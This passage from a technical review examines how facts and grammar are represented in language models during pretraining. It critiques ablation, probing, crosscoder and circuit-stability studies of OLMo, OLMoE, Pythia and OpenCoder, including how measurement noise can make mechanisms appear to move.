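Other differences between the models may also matter. OLMo has twice as many layers as OLMoE and uses about five times as many parameters per token. OLMoE's training text also gives more weight to code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data and say they control for it where applicable, but they describe no analysis that does so. To attribute the steadier neurons to the experts, researchers would need a dense model with the same depth and active size as OLMoE, trained on the same text.

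### Removing the important parts

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these components by masking them and measuring how much of the HIT@10 score the models lost, averaged over checkpoints.

| Masked | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Top head | 16.5% | 0.06% |
| Top ten heads | 50.4% | 9.4% |
| Top 1% of MLP neurons | 96.2% | 35.5% |

The result for heads is more convincing. Removing ten heads reduced OLMoE's performance less than OLMo's, even though ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's 256 and only 1% of OLMo's 1,024. The drop also shrank over training in OLMoE but showed no clear trend in OLMo.

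OLMo's 96% loss is harder to interpret, because masking can break a model's general ability to produce text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 9.59 to 42,024. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes similar collapses in all 21 models tested, in some cases after masking only three neurons. These critical neurons cluster especially in the output matrices of MLP layers, which contain the vectors that Wang and colleagues removed. If the 3,500 masked neurons included even one critical neuron, OLMo could have failed on every prompt, whether or not its facts were stored in those neurons.

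Wang and colleagues don't report perplexity after the masking or the effect of masking the same number of random neurons, either of which would have helped to settle this. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran a random control on a later, instruction-tuned version of OLMoE. Removing a random 10% of its expert neurons lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, from 68% to 54%. Removing the 10% that contributed most on maths text lowered it to zero. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but they tested each ablated model only on matching tasks, so this control doesn't show whether the model lost only its ability to do maths.

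Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion and called OLMoE fragile. For each relation, they blocked the ten experts with the most high-scoring neurons. Those experts contain 10,240 neurons in total, about 1% of the model's neurons. In the five relations they tabulated, the mean reciprocal rank of the answer (the average of 1 divided by its rank) fell by 18% to 46%.

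The two studies measured different things, but the sizes of the losses are compatible. They reached different conclusions mainly because they compared OLMoE with different models. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen1.5-MoE, a deeper mixture-of-experts model that lost less in four of the five relations, while the later study compared it with OLMo. Li and colleagues also overstate OLMoE's loss in their abstract, where they give it as 76%. In their table, the score for capitals falls from 1.00 to 0.76, a loss of 24%.

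Another test, with a better-matched dense model, also counts against robustness. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo 2 1B, which has the same number of layers and a similar number of active parameters. He added random noise to the hidden states and checked whether a probe could still separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. OLMoE's probes failed at about a quarter of the noise level that OLMo 2's tolerated. He used noise of the same absolute size in both models, although OLMoE's MLP outputs are much smaller, and he didn't test facts. But the result makes it hard to call mixture-of-experts models robust in general.

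### A concentrated core and distributed knowledge

Wang and colleagues claim that OLMoE builds a concentrated core of neurons and also that it stores knowledge in a distributed way. Their evidence for the core is the overlap and a measure of concentration. At each checkpoint, they added up the increases in neurons' absolute scores since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share from the 1% of neurons with the largest increases. For MLP neurons, this share averaged 48.9% in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo.

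The measure selects a new 1% at every checkpoint, so a model that strengthened a completely different set of neurons each time could also reach 48.9%. The figure therefore can't show that nearly half of the increases keep reinforcing the same neurons, which is how they interpret it.

The 1% is also a looser cutoff in OLMoE. Only an eighth of its expert neurons are active on any one token, so 1% of all of them can be as much as 8% of the active ones, and a larger fraction naturally accounts for more of the gains.

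The evidence for distributed storage is that masking neurons causes only a moderate drop in performance. Distributed storage is compatible with a concentrated core, because a neuron can contribute a lot and still have substitutes. HIT@10 also misses some of the damage, because it stays the same when the correct answer falls from first to tenth place. When the answer is the first letter of a word, ten guesses cover more than a third of the alphabet.

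OLMo showed the opposite pattern, with gains spread more widely, but masking its top neurons destroyed almost everything. The concentration of gains therefore seems a poor guide to how a model stores facts, since by that measure OLMo would be the more distributed of the two.

Li and colleagues also found some concentration within single prompts. OLMoE's HIT@10 was below 0.2 with one expert active per layer and 0.81 with three. A fourth raised it only to 0.83, the same as the full model's score with eight. Each answer therefore depends mostly on a few experts, although different prompts may use different ones. The ablations support the claim that OLMoE depends less than OLMo on the components with the highest scores, but not the broader claim that its storage is distributed.

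### Neurons that change inside steady experts

Zhou and colleagues tracked OLMoE's neurons through 34 pretraining checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.2 million. They also studied seven checkpoints of OpenMoE, another public mixture-of-experts model, from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They used texts from 11 domains, including medicine, law and code. Their importance score multiplies a neuron's gate by its activation, combines the results over all the tokens in a text, and scales them by the length of the vector the neuron writes. The score measures how much a neuron adds to the hidden state, but not whether this helps the model answer a question.

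They ranked the neurons in each layer at every checkpoint. They also ranked the experts by the total importance of their neurons. The table gives the correlations between rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

| Compared | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints (median) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neurons, first and last checkpoint (mean) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
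| Experts, first and last checkpoint (mean) | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the expert ranking was steadier than the neuron ranking in 99% of OLMoE's comparisons and 76% of OpenMoE's. This is partly because an expert's total combines 1,024 neurons in OLMoE and 8,192 in OpenMoE, so many small changes cancel out. Over the whole of training, the expert ranking changed a great deal and was only modestly steadier than the neuron ranking.

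To check whether the neurons were just following the router, Zhou and colleagues picked 240 cases in OLMoE in which at most 5% of the routing load had moved between neighbouring checkpoints but the neuron ranking had changed noticeably. The pattern recurred on new text in 209 of them. Because the researchers picked the 240 cases for showing this pattern, and they make up only about 4% of all the OLMoE comparisons, the test shows that neurons can reorganise under stable routing, but not how often they do. The changes weren't just noise, since the largest 1% went in the same direction on new text 89% of the time.

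The neurons' role as a group changed much less. After 20 billion tokens, the most important neurons for two text samples from the same domain overlapped by 71%, compared with 21% for samples from different domains. This gap hardly changed during the rest of pretraining, even though which neurons were important kept changing.

This qualifies the claim that OLMoE preserves its core throughout training. Neighbouring checkpoints can overlap heavily even if the set of top neurons drifts slowly. Wang and colleagues found such drift themselves, with only about 13% of the top MLP neurons at step 100,000 still in the set at step 300,000. Early consolidation reasonably describes how importance is spread over OLMoE's layers, and perhaps its routing, but not its individual neurons.

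The later study doesn't refute the rise in overlap to 44.2%, because a ranking of all neurons mostly reflects the unimportant ones. Their order may change while the top 1% becomes more stable. The study also doesn't test the difference from OLMo, because Zhou and colleagues didn't track a dense model.

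## What probes and learned features read from hidden states over training

A model can keep the same information in its hidden states while the neurons that write it change. Some researchers therefore ignore the neurons and test what they can read from the hidden state at each checkpoint. For facts, the most interesting hidden state is the one at the last token of the subject, because enrichment should make "Paris" readable from the hidden state at "France". Few studies have examined this position during training, and much of the evidence concerns grammar or prompt format.

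### Reading a property from a hidden state

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. If the probe classifies the new examples accurately, some direction in the hidden state separates the classes. But the researchers chose that direction using their labels, and the model's later layers may not use it.

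A property that a probe detects in hidden states may not come from training. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) compared eight pretrained models with networks that had random weights, using probes for two kinds of information about geometric constraints. For one kind, the random networks scored 0.68 to 0.69 out of 1, and the pretrained models scored only 0.04 to 0.05 higher. An untrained network's hidden states still contain a scrambled form of its input, which can be enough for a probe. Researchers therefore need to run the same probe on the untrained model to determine when a model learns something.

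Linear relation maps are closer to recall. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted them in Olmo 3 7B. For one relation, such a map approximates the model's own computation f, which takes the subject's hidden state s to the final hidden state o:

o ≈ average over i of [ f(sᵢ) + β · Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) ]

The sᵢ are the states of a few reference subjects (eight here). Jᵢ is the Jacobian of f at sᵢ, a matrix of how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. The first term is the same for every subject, so the map tends to give nearly the same answer for all of them unless a factor β above 1 strengthens the second term.

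A map is faithful if its top token matches the model's own top token, even if the model is wrong. The map for capitals did this 87.5% of the time and the map for people's fathers 7.5%. When a map scores low, the model may still have the facts but extract them in a way that is too nonlinear for the map to match. A map can also score high by predicting a common first token. For people's universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects.

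Rohweder and colleagues then built a similar approximation from the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation. Across 28 relations, the maps tended to be more faithful when this approximation ranked the model's answers higher (correlation 0.74). So the maps work best for attributes that the subject's state promotes even when the prompt names no relation, which is roughly what enrichment should produce.

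### How often a pair has to appear

Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Rohweder and colleagues build on, found that part of the variation between relations comes from the training text. They compared maps fitted in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B after 41 billion tokens with maps from the finished models, and counted how often each subject and its attribute had appeared together in the text.

They also tested whether the maps could change the model's answer. Inverting a map gives the edit to the subject's state that should turn one attribute into another, such as "Paris" into "Rome". A map's causality is how often the model gives the new attribute after this edit. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and attributes had appeared together at least about 2,000 times in OLMo-7B, 4,400 times in OLMo-1B and 1,100 times in GPT-J. Some relations had good maps at lower counts.

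The stage of training made little difference once they took these counts into account, so there is no single point at which a model starts to encode attributes linearly. If the pairs of one relation each appeared 20,000 times, spread evenly over OLMo-7B's roughly 2 trillion tokens, they would pass 2,000 appearances after about 200 billion tokens. If they each appeared only 3,000 times, they would take two thirds of the run. The order in which OLMo-7B learned Hakimi and colleagues' facts also fits this pattern. It learned the location facts before the name facts, and the location facts used much more common words.

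These are correlations across relations, so the thresholds don't apply to single facts. The comparison also starts at 41 billion tokens. In the biography models, the extraction route formed before most of the facts did. If OLMo built its own route in the first few billion tokens, the stage of training could have mattered a lot before the first measurement.

Frequency can also mislead a probe. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they predicted the model's choice from how often each country had appeared in its training data, which country the prompt named first, and the countries' true areas. They then removed each predictor in turn and measured the drop in prediction accuracy to see how well that predictor explained the model's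 choices.

Chan and colleagues first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus 0.1% worked comparisons. How often countries appeared in the text best explained the models' choices around step 200, but this effect had faded by step 1,000. Position then became the best explanation, and the countries' true areas began to matter around step 2,500. When they evened out how often countries appeared in the natural text, the frequency phase became much weaker, so the uneven frequencies were causing it. OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes.

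Because this test looks only at outputs, it can't show when a country's area enters the hidden state. A model might encode the areas long before it can compare them. But a probe for area early in training could easily be reading how familiar the country's name is, because area correlates with how often the country appears in the text (0.62 on logarithmic scales).

### Readable before the model can express it

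The model's own output can also lag behind its hidden states because the final matrix is still learning. If w is the row of that matrix for one token, the token's logit is h · w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A logit can rise because the final matrix changes, even if the hidden state does not. *Learning to Read Out* separates the effects of changes in each by decoding one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's final matrix. On ordinary text, the next-token loss for Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 256 was 1.50 nats lower with the final matrix from step 1,000 than with the one from step 256.

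The same study tested grammar with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states was almost perfect at telling singular from plural, while the model's own choices were at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone were also near chance, so the hidden-state probe must have relied on something the network had computed. Here, though, no matrix from an intermediate checkpoint could extract the answer from those states, so the matrix can't have been the only reason the model failed.

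In models with 31 million parameters, raising the learning rate of the final matrix alone closed a similar gap sooner, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Such a gap is a problem for any score that uses the final matrix, including the neuron scores that Wang and colleagues tracked, but mostly early in training. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600.

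### Readable, but not a lever

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a much longer gap in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tasks, which gave 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family. For each combination, Xun trained a probe on the hidden state, measured how well the model's output separated right from wrong answers, and then added the probe's direction to the hidden state to see whether the answer changed.

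The probes scored at least 0.99 everywhere, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's outputs took far longer:

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

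Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect averaged over the tasks was no larger than that of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were opposite to the intended one, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only helpful effect was in the 12B model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would exceed the random-direction threshold by chance.

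The representations never reliably became causal in this experiment, although according to the paper's subtitle they "become readable before they become causal". The experiment therefore didn't measure when the lag between the two ended. It also missed the start of the lag, because the probes already worked at the first checkpoint, step 1,000.

None of the four tasks is about facts. Xun describes them as contrasts in answer format, with variations that add distracting cues, set the target against a learned prior, or add related but wrong material. A probe that is nearly perfect after 1,000 steps at every model size may well be detecting something visible in the prompt. Xun had no untrained model to check this against.

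The steering result is also weaker than it looks. The basic edit adds a vector of length 1, and its largest effect was 0.016 logits, which is below the experiment's noise level in the two largest models. Stronger edits had no effect either, but the paper doesn't list their strengths. Xun also reports that reading came before steering in 11 out of 11 "pattern-1" cases, but that pattern is defined by the milestones coming in this order. A smaller replication on two OLMo 2 models went in the same direction, though he rates it as weak.

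A better reason not to apply this lag to facts is that Xun steered along a direction chosen for reading hidden states, which may be a poor direction for changing them. Merullo and colleagues derived their edits from the model's own computation, and for common relations those edits changed the answer, with no sign that this had to wait until late in training. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But on this evidence, attributes of common entities can be both readable and usable fairly early.

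Xun also found that a widely used public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step labels. He replaced it with a correct copy before taking his measurements. A study using the faulty files would have found perfect stability for part of training.

### Features that appear, last and fade

Probes find only what researchers have labels for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, or features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, because feature 300 in one has nothing to do with feature 300 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once:

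f = ReLU( Σ E_c x_c + b )

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the hidden state of the same token at checkpoint c, and x̂_c is its reconstruction. All checkpoints share the list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own matrices E_c and D_c, so a feature can be strong at one checkpoint and almost absent at another while keeping the same index. A feature can also persist when different neurons produce it at different checkpoints.

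In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Their tasks test whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject, and no example requires a fact about the world.

For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would hurt agreement at each of three checkpoints, and divided the absolute effects by their sum. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

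| Feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| the word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| compound nouns, as in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| multi-word names and titles | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance tended to shift during training from features for particular words and word pieces to features for whole grammatical classes. Accuracy rose from about chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of the two, so the model's internal organisation kept changing after its performance had stopped improving. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period. In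 BLOOM, which is multilingual, some features for single languages gave way to features shared by several languages.

A feature that "vanishes" here no longer affects agreement, but it may still be active and useful for something else. The feature for multi-word names is the closest in the table to factual recall. Its late rise shows only when it began to matter for choosing verbs, and the model could have recognised names long before that. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature helped or hurt agreement.

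The choice of checkpoints can greatly affect how many features seem to vanish during training. *Learning to Read Out* applied a crosscoder to the final matrix of Pythia-1B rather than to its hidden states. It found that 24% of features peaked early and then decayed when the series started at initialisation, but only 0.02% did when it started at step 256. Bayazit and colleagues' first Pythia checkpoint, at 128 million tokens, is at about step 61, and the 1-billion-token checkpoint in the table is at about step 480. A different series could have changed their share of vanishing features.

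Other studies have also found that the start of training is unusual. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones form later. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that the rate at which new features appear falls about 40-fold within the first 1% of training, and that some early features last throughout. If OLMo-7B follows the same pattern, Hakimi and colleagues' first checkpoint, roughly 1% of the way through training, comes after the period when new features appear fastest.

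### Do the early layers settle first?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured the hidden states of every layer in Pythia-410M from step 1 to the end of training. One of their measures, prompt entropy, is low when a layer's vectors for the tokens in a text lie mostly along a few directions. To compute it, they form the matrix of dot products between every pair of token vectors, divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, and take the entropy of the resulting shares. This is the same formula as Ou and colleagues' circuit entropy. Prompt entropy is highest when the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, and zero when they all point the same way.

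The earliest layers changed very little after an initial phase. The middle layers changed most. Their entropy kept falling during training, and their hidden states came to turn less sharply from one token to the next. Skean and colleagues suggest that the first layers mainly assemble tokens into words and then have little left to learn. The biography models also learned very early to combine the tokens of a name, though this may be because their training text was repetitive.

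These measures don't show whether subject enrichment develops late, even though much of it happens in the middle layers. They cover every token in ordinary Wikipedia text, and most tokens aren't the end of a subject's name. They also describe how the vectors are arranged, not what they contain. A layer could replace "Rome" with "Paris" in the state for "France" and leave the entropy unchanged. The early layers, where the measures change little, could likewise still be taking in new facts, so the result can't confirm or rule out Ou and colleagues' claim that the lower layers enrich subjects after the upper ones have adapted.

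It is also consistent with the relatively steady heads that Hakimi and colleagues found in layers 10 to 18 of OLMo-7B, because a head can keep its role while the vectors it copies change.

Probing for attributes in the subject's hidden state would be a more direct test. Ravfogel and colleagues trained such probes at every layer of five language models and could read attributes linearly in all five. They used finished models, so their results don't show when during pretraining the attributes become readable.

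## How much of the measured movement is real

Many heads and neurons that rank as important for recall at one checkpoint no longer do at the next, even when the model still gives the same answers. The way researchers measure importance could produce some of this turnover even if the model's recall mechanism never changed.

### How a fixed mechanism can seem to move

Noise in the scores is the simplest cause of apparent movement. Researchers estimate each neuron's importance from a limited set of prompts, and other prompts would give slightly different scores. If two measurements of an unchanged network have a correlation of 0.9 and the scores are normally distributed, the two sets of top 1% neurons will share only about 54% of their members, a Jaccard overlap of 0.37.

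Neuron rankings are especially sensitive to the choice of prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, across six tasks and five fully trained models. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the set for any one prompt. The scoring method also affects which circuits are found. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG, which Ou and colleagues used to find circuits for new facts, with another gradient-based method. For circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the two methods' results for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

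A hard cut-off can turn a tiny change into a departure, as it probably did for some of the fact-answer heads in OLMo-7B.

Uneven gaps between checkpoints distort the apparent speed of change, as they probably did for OLMo's neurons. Wide gaps can also hide movement, since a neuron that leaves and comes back between two checkpoints looks as if it had stayed.

Backup components can also make recall appear to move. If two heads can each supply the answer, a slight shift in their balance can change which one ranks first, even if the model used both throughout.

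A high score doesn't show where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Li and Subramani, found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where causal methods locate a fact does not predict where an edit will change it. So even when the top-scoring layer differs between two checkpoints, the fact may not have moved.

### A test with a measured noise level

The strictest test of these problems concerns Python grammar rather than facts. Wilam followed 169 constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", through 35 pretraining checkpoints of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens, all at a constant learning rate.

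For each construct, Wilam measured how strongly each of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons responded when the construct was used as code. He subtracted the neuron's response to the same word in a string, a comment or a name, then divided the difference by the neuron's ordinary variation. The 5% of neurons with the largest results, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers. This method selects neurons by how they respond, so many of them may contribute little to the prediction.

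To measure noise, every set of prompts was drawn twice, with the same basic structures but different surrounding code. At a single checkpoint, the two carrier sets shared 84% of their members, so 16% of the carriers differed with no training in between. The real noise level is probably somewhat higher, because the two draws used the same basic structures.

Only 16 constructs have positions where the grammar fixes or narrows down the next token. The model's loss at these positions had generally stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, but the model came to depend more on the current carriers for these constructs. At 4 billion tokens, removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training.

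The membership of the carrier sets never settled. The table gives the turnover that remains after subtracting the 16% due to noise.

| Distance between checkpoints | Period | First reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 4 to 84 billion tokens | 54% | 19% |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 40% | 30% |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | after 84 billion tokens | 53% | 35% |

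Change slowed at every distance but stayed well above the noise. The cut-off can't explain this, because sets ranging from 744 to 14,424 neurons changed at nearly the same rate relative to the maximum possible change.

Uneven checkpoint spacing almost led Wilam to a false conclusion. At first, he counted a construct as settled if it kept 70% of its carriers up to a later checkpoint with 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. By this rule, twelve constructs settled at the same point, 1.527 trillion tokens. But that point was so close to the end of training that only the nearest comparison checkpoints were available. One construct kept 72% of its carriers when the later checkpoint had 1.25 times as many tokens, but 61% when it had 1.56 times as many. When he required the result to hold at different distances, no construct counted as settled.

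He then inserted artificial settling points into the measured curves to check that the corrected rule could find them. It detected over 99% of the abrupt ones at every position he tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected nearly all the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later, so the carriers could still settle gradually late in training. Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, so he is less likely to have chosen his analysis to show that they don't.

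### Do the old carriers still matter?

At the end of training, Wilam removed the carrier neurons he had identified at 84 billion tokens, 14% of which were still in the current set. This raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set did (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). He concludes that the effect of removing the old carriers can't be distinguished from that of removing a random set, and that recall now depends on the current carriers.

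The old carriers had lost importance overall but still mattered for some constructs, and the second claim is better supported than the first. Removing the old carriers did 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current ones, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.77. But for 4 of the 14 constructs in this test, removing the old carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. If the old carriers were no better than random, that should happen for about one construct in 321. They perhaps still mattered for these constructs because some of them were also current carriers.

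Neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint in 57% of 18 million departures, compared with 17% for matched neurons outside the set at the same moment. Measurement noise explains few of these departures, because in 92.5% of them the neuron's response fell by more than the difference between its two measurements. The sets as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that the carriers at any checkpoint are a changing sample from that pool.

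Some of the difference between 57% and 17% can be explained without a special pool of neurons. About a third of the neurons that left the top 5% were still in the top 10%, so they were closer to the cut-off than a typical neuron outside the set. Comparing the neurons that left with others equally close to the cut-off would show how much of the difference remains.

### Five possible causes

Wilam discusses five reasons why the carriers might keep changing after the loss has stopped falling:

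1. Random noise in training could move the weights freely in directions that don't affect the loss. At a constant learning rate, the speed of change should then stay constant, and it should be lower for common constructs. Instead it fell, and how common a construct was made no clear difference.
2. Newly learned constructs could take over neurons and push out the old carriers. There is weak support for this, since turnover was slightly higher for constructs when the other carrier sets grew more. But the neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, which is the opposite of what competition should produce.
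3. A neuron's role could widen to related constructs while its response to the original one weakens. At first, departing neurons did seem to move to constructs that shared a word with the old one. This pattern disappeared when Wilam removed the comparisons that his choice of prompts had biased.
4. Many sets of neurons could do the same job equally well, and training could move the model among them. This would explain why the loss stays flat while the carriers change, and why departed neurons return.
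5. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, could move them even without a training signal. It probably contributes little, because the weights that Wilam measured grew by more than 80% over the run.

To test the idea of free movement, he measured how far the MLP weights in one layer travelled. An optimiser like Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If successive steps were independent, D of them would move a weight by about

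η√D

At OpenCoder's learning rate of 0.0003, the random-walk distance for 25,000 steps is about 0.047. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights covered about 65% of the random-walk distance early in training and 30% late. These percentages are approximate because OpenCoder's optimiser settings are unpublished, but the decline shows that a growing share of the movement cancelled out.

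The fourth explanation fits best, probably in combination with the first. Noise would keep the weights moving, but within a range of networks that perform equally well, and this range would narrow over training. Wilam worked out this account after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why the range should narrow at a constant learning rate. Because a single run can't separate the causes, he proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

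### A stable algorithm with changing heads

Other studies, which measure different things, find that something does persist. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found circuits for four simple tasks throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One was indirect-object identification, the "Mary and John" task that Dahiya and Blondin also used.

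In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in the fifth layer started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens. It suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the correct name or suppresses the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model had used these steps all along. At each checkpoint, they selected the heads that fitted each role and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them, as a share of the effect of all components that could have contributed. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It didn't drop sharply when individual heads changed roles, including in larger models.

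This test used newly selected heads at every checkpoint, so it shows that the steps persisted but not that any particular head did. The paper suggests that backup heads may have kept performance stable, but does not test this. The tasks are also simple enough for small models, and a harder task might allow several algorithms.

The overlap between circuits was generally higher and steadier in the larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name still changed a lot late in training.

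### Grammar neurons that stay in place

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M.

They first scored every MLP neuron at the position of the subject. They then looked for the smallest number of top-scoring neurons that were at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. If G is the model's preference for the correct verb, and G′ is the preference after replacing the neurons' activations with averages, then

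necessity = (G − G′) / G

Sufficiency measures how far the model's choice moves towards the other verb form when the neurons' activations are replaced with those for the other form of the subject, such as "keys" instead of "key".

All eleven models had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000, but their circuits kept changing. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer at first carried nearly all the information about the subject to the position that predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers lower had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This is a strict criterion, because a change in the third head alone is enough to fail it, and that head may contribute very little. But the change of leading head in Pythia-1B is much too large to be explained by how the heads are ranked.

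The neurons were far more stable. In Pythia-1B, 21 neurons met the 50% criterion at step 18,000. All 21 were in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final set. In the ten smaller models, a median of 85% of the neurons in each run's smallest set appeared in every set after step 8,000. Sets of this size drawn at random from Pythia-1B's 131,000 MLP neurons would have almost no overlap. As the leading head changed, the top-scoring neurons increasingly worked through the new one.

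The measure also responds to real disturbances. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed rose sharply when the loss spiked in the two runs that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers.

This result seems to conflict with the drifting carriers in OpenCoder, but Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen neurons by their effect on the answer, while Wilam selected thousands by their response to the input. A model could keep the few neurons that most affect the answer while the much larger set of responsive neurons changes. Set size alone may not explain the difference, since Wilam's smaller sets drifted just as much, although even these had hundreds of neurons. The models and tasks also differ, so a fair comparison would apply both methods to the same checkpoints.

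The circuits that handle semantic roles, such as who does something and with what instrument, seem to settle only partly during pretraining. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas report in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* that 28 components account for 89–92% of the attribution, and that the circuits form gradually. In Wilam's summary of their results for Pythia-1B, the top 20 components had largely settled between step 128 and step 5,000, depending on the role, but the strengths of the connections between them kept changing until the end of training. Whether these circuits appear to move late in training therefore depends on whether researchers track their components or their connections.

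### Leaving the ranking without leaving the mechanism

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads across eight to ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE. The test prompts were random tokens that contained a pair A B and ended with a second A. A head qualified if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions. The overlap between the earliest qualifying heads and the final ones was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

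These similar figures arose in different ways. In OLMo, no head dropped out. The model started with one qualifying head and ended with three, so the overlap could not have exceeded 1/3. In the other two models, strong early heads lost the pattern. The attention ratios of OLMoE's two leading heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Noise can't explain drops of this size. Xu calculated the same ratio for randomly chosen positions at five Pythia checkpoints, and 99% of the values were below about 2 at each checkpoint. This 99th percentile hardly changed during training, so a fixed threshold of 50 means much the same at every checkpoint.

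Xu then switched off the heads that had lost the pattern and compared the drop in accuracy with that from switching off random heads in the same layers. In Pythia, switching off the heads that had lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but had no effect at the end of training. By then these heads had become attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token of the text, and were really no longer part of the circuit.

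OLMoE's two former leading heads had instead come to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is an earlier step in the same copying process. Removing just the second of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than removing random heads did. This is a large loss, because the finished models completed only about 4–5% of these artificial prompts correctly. Removing another OLMoE head, which did not qualify as an induction head at any checkpoint, lowered accuracy by about as much.

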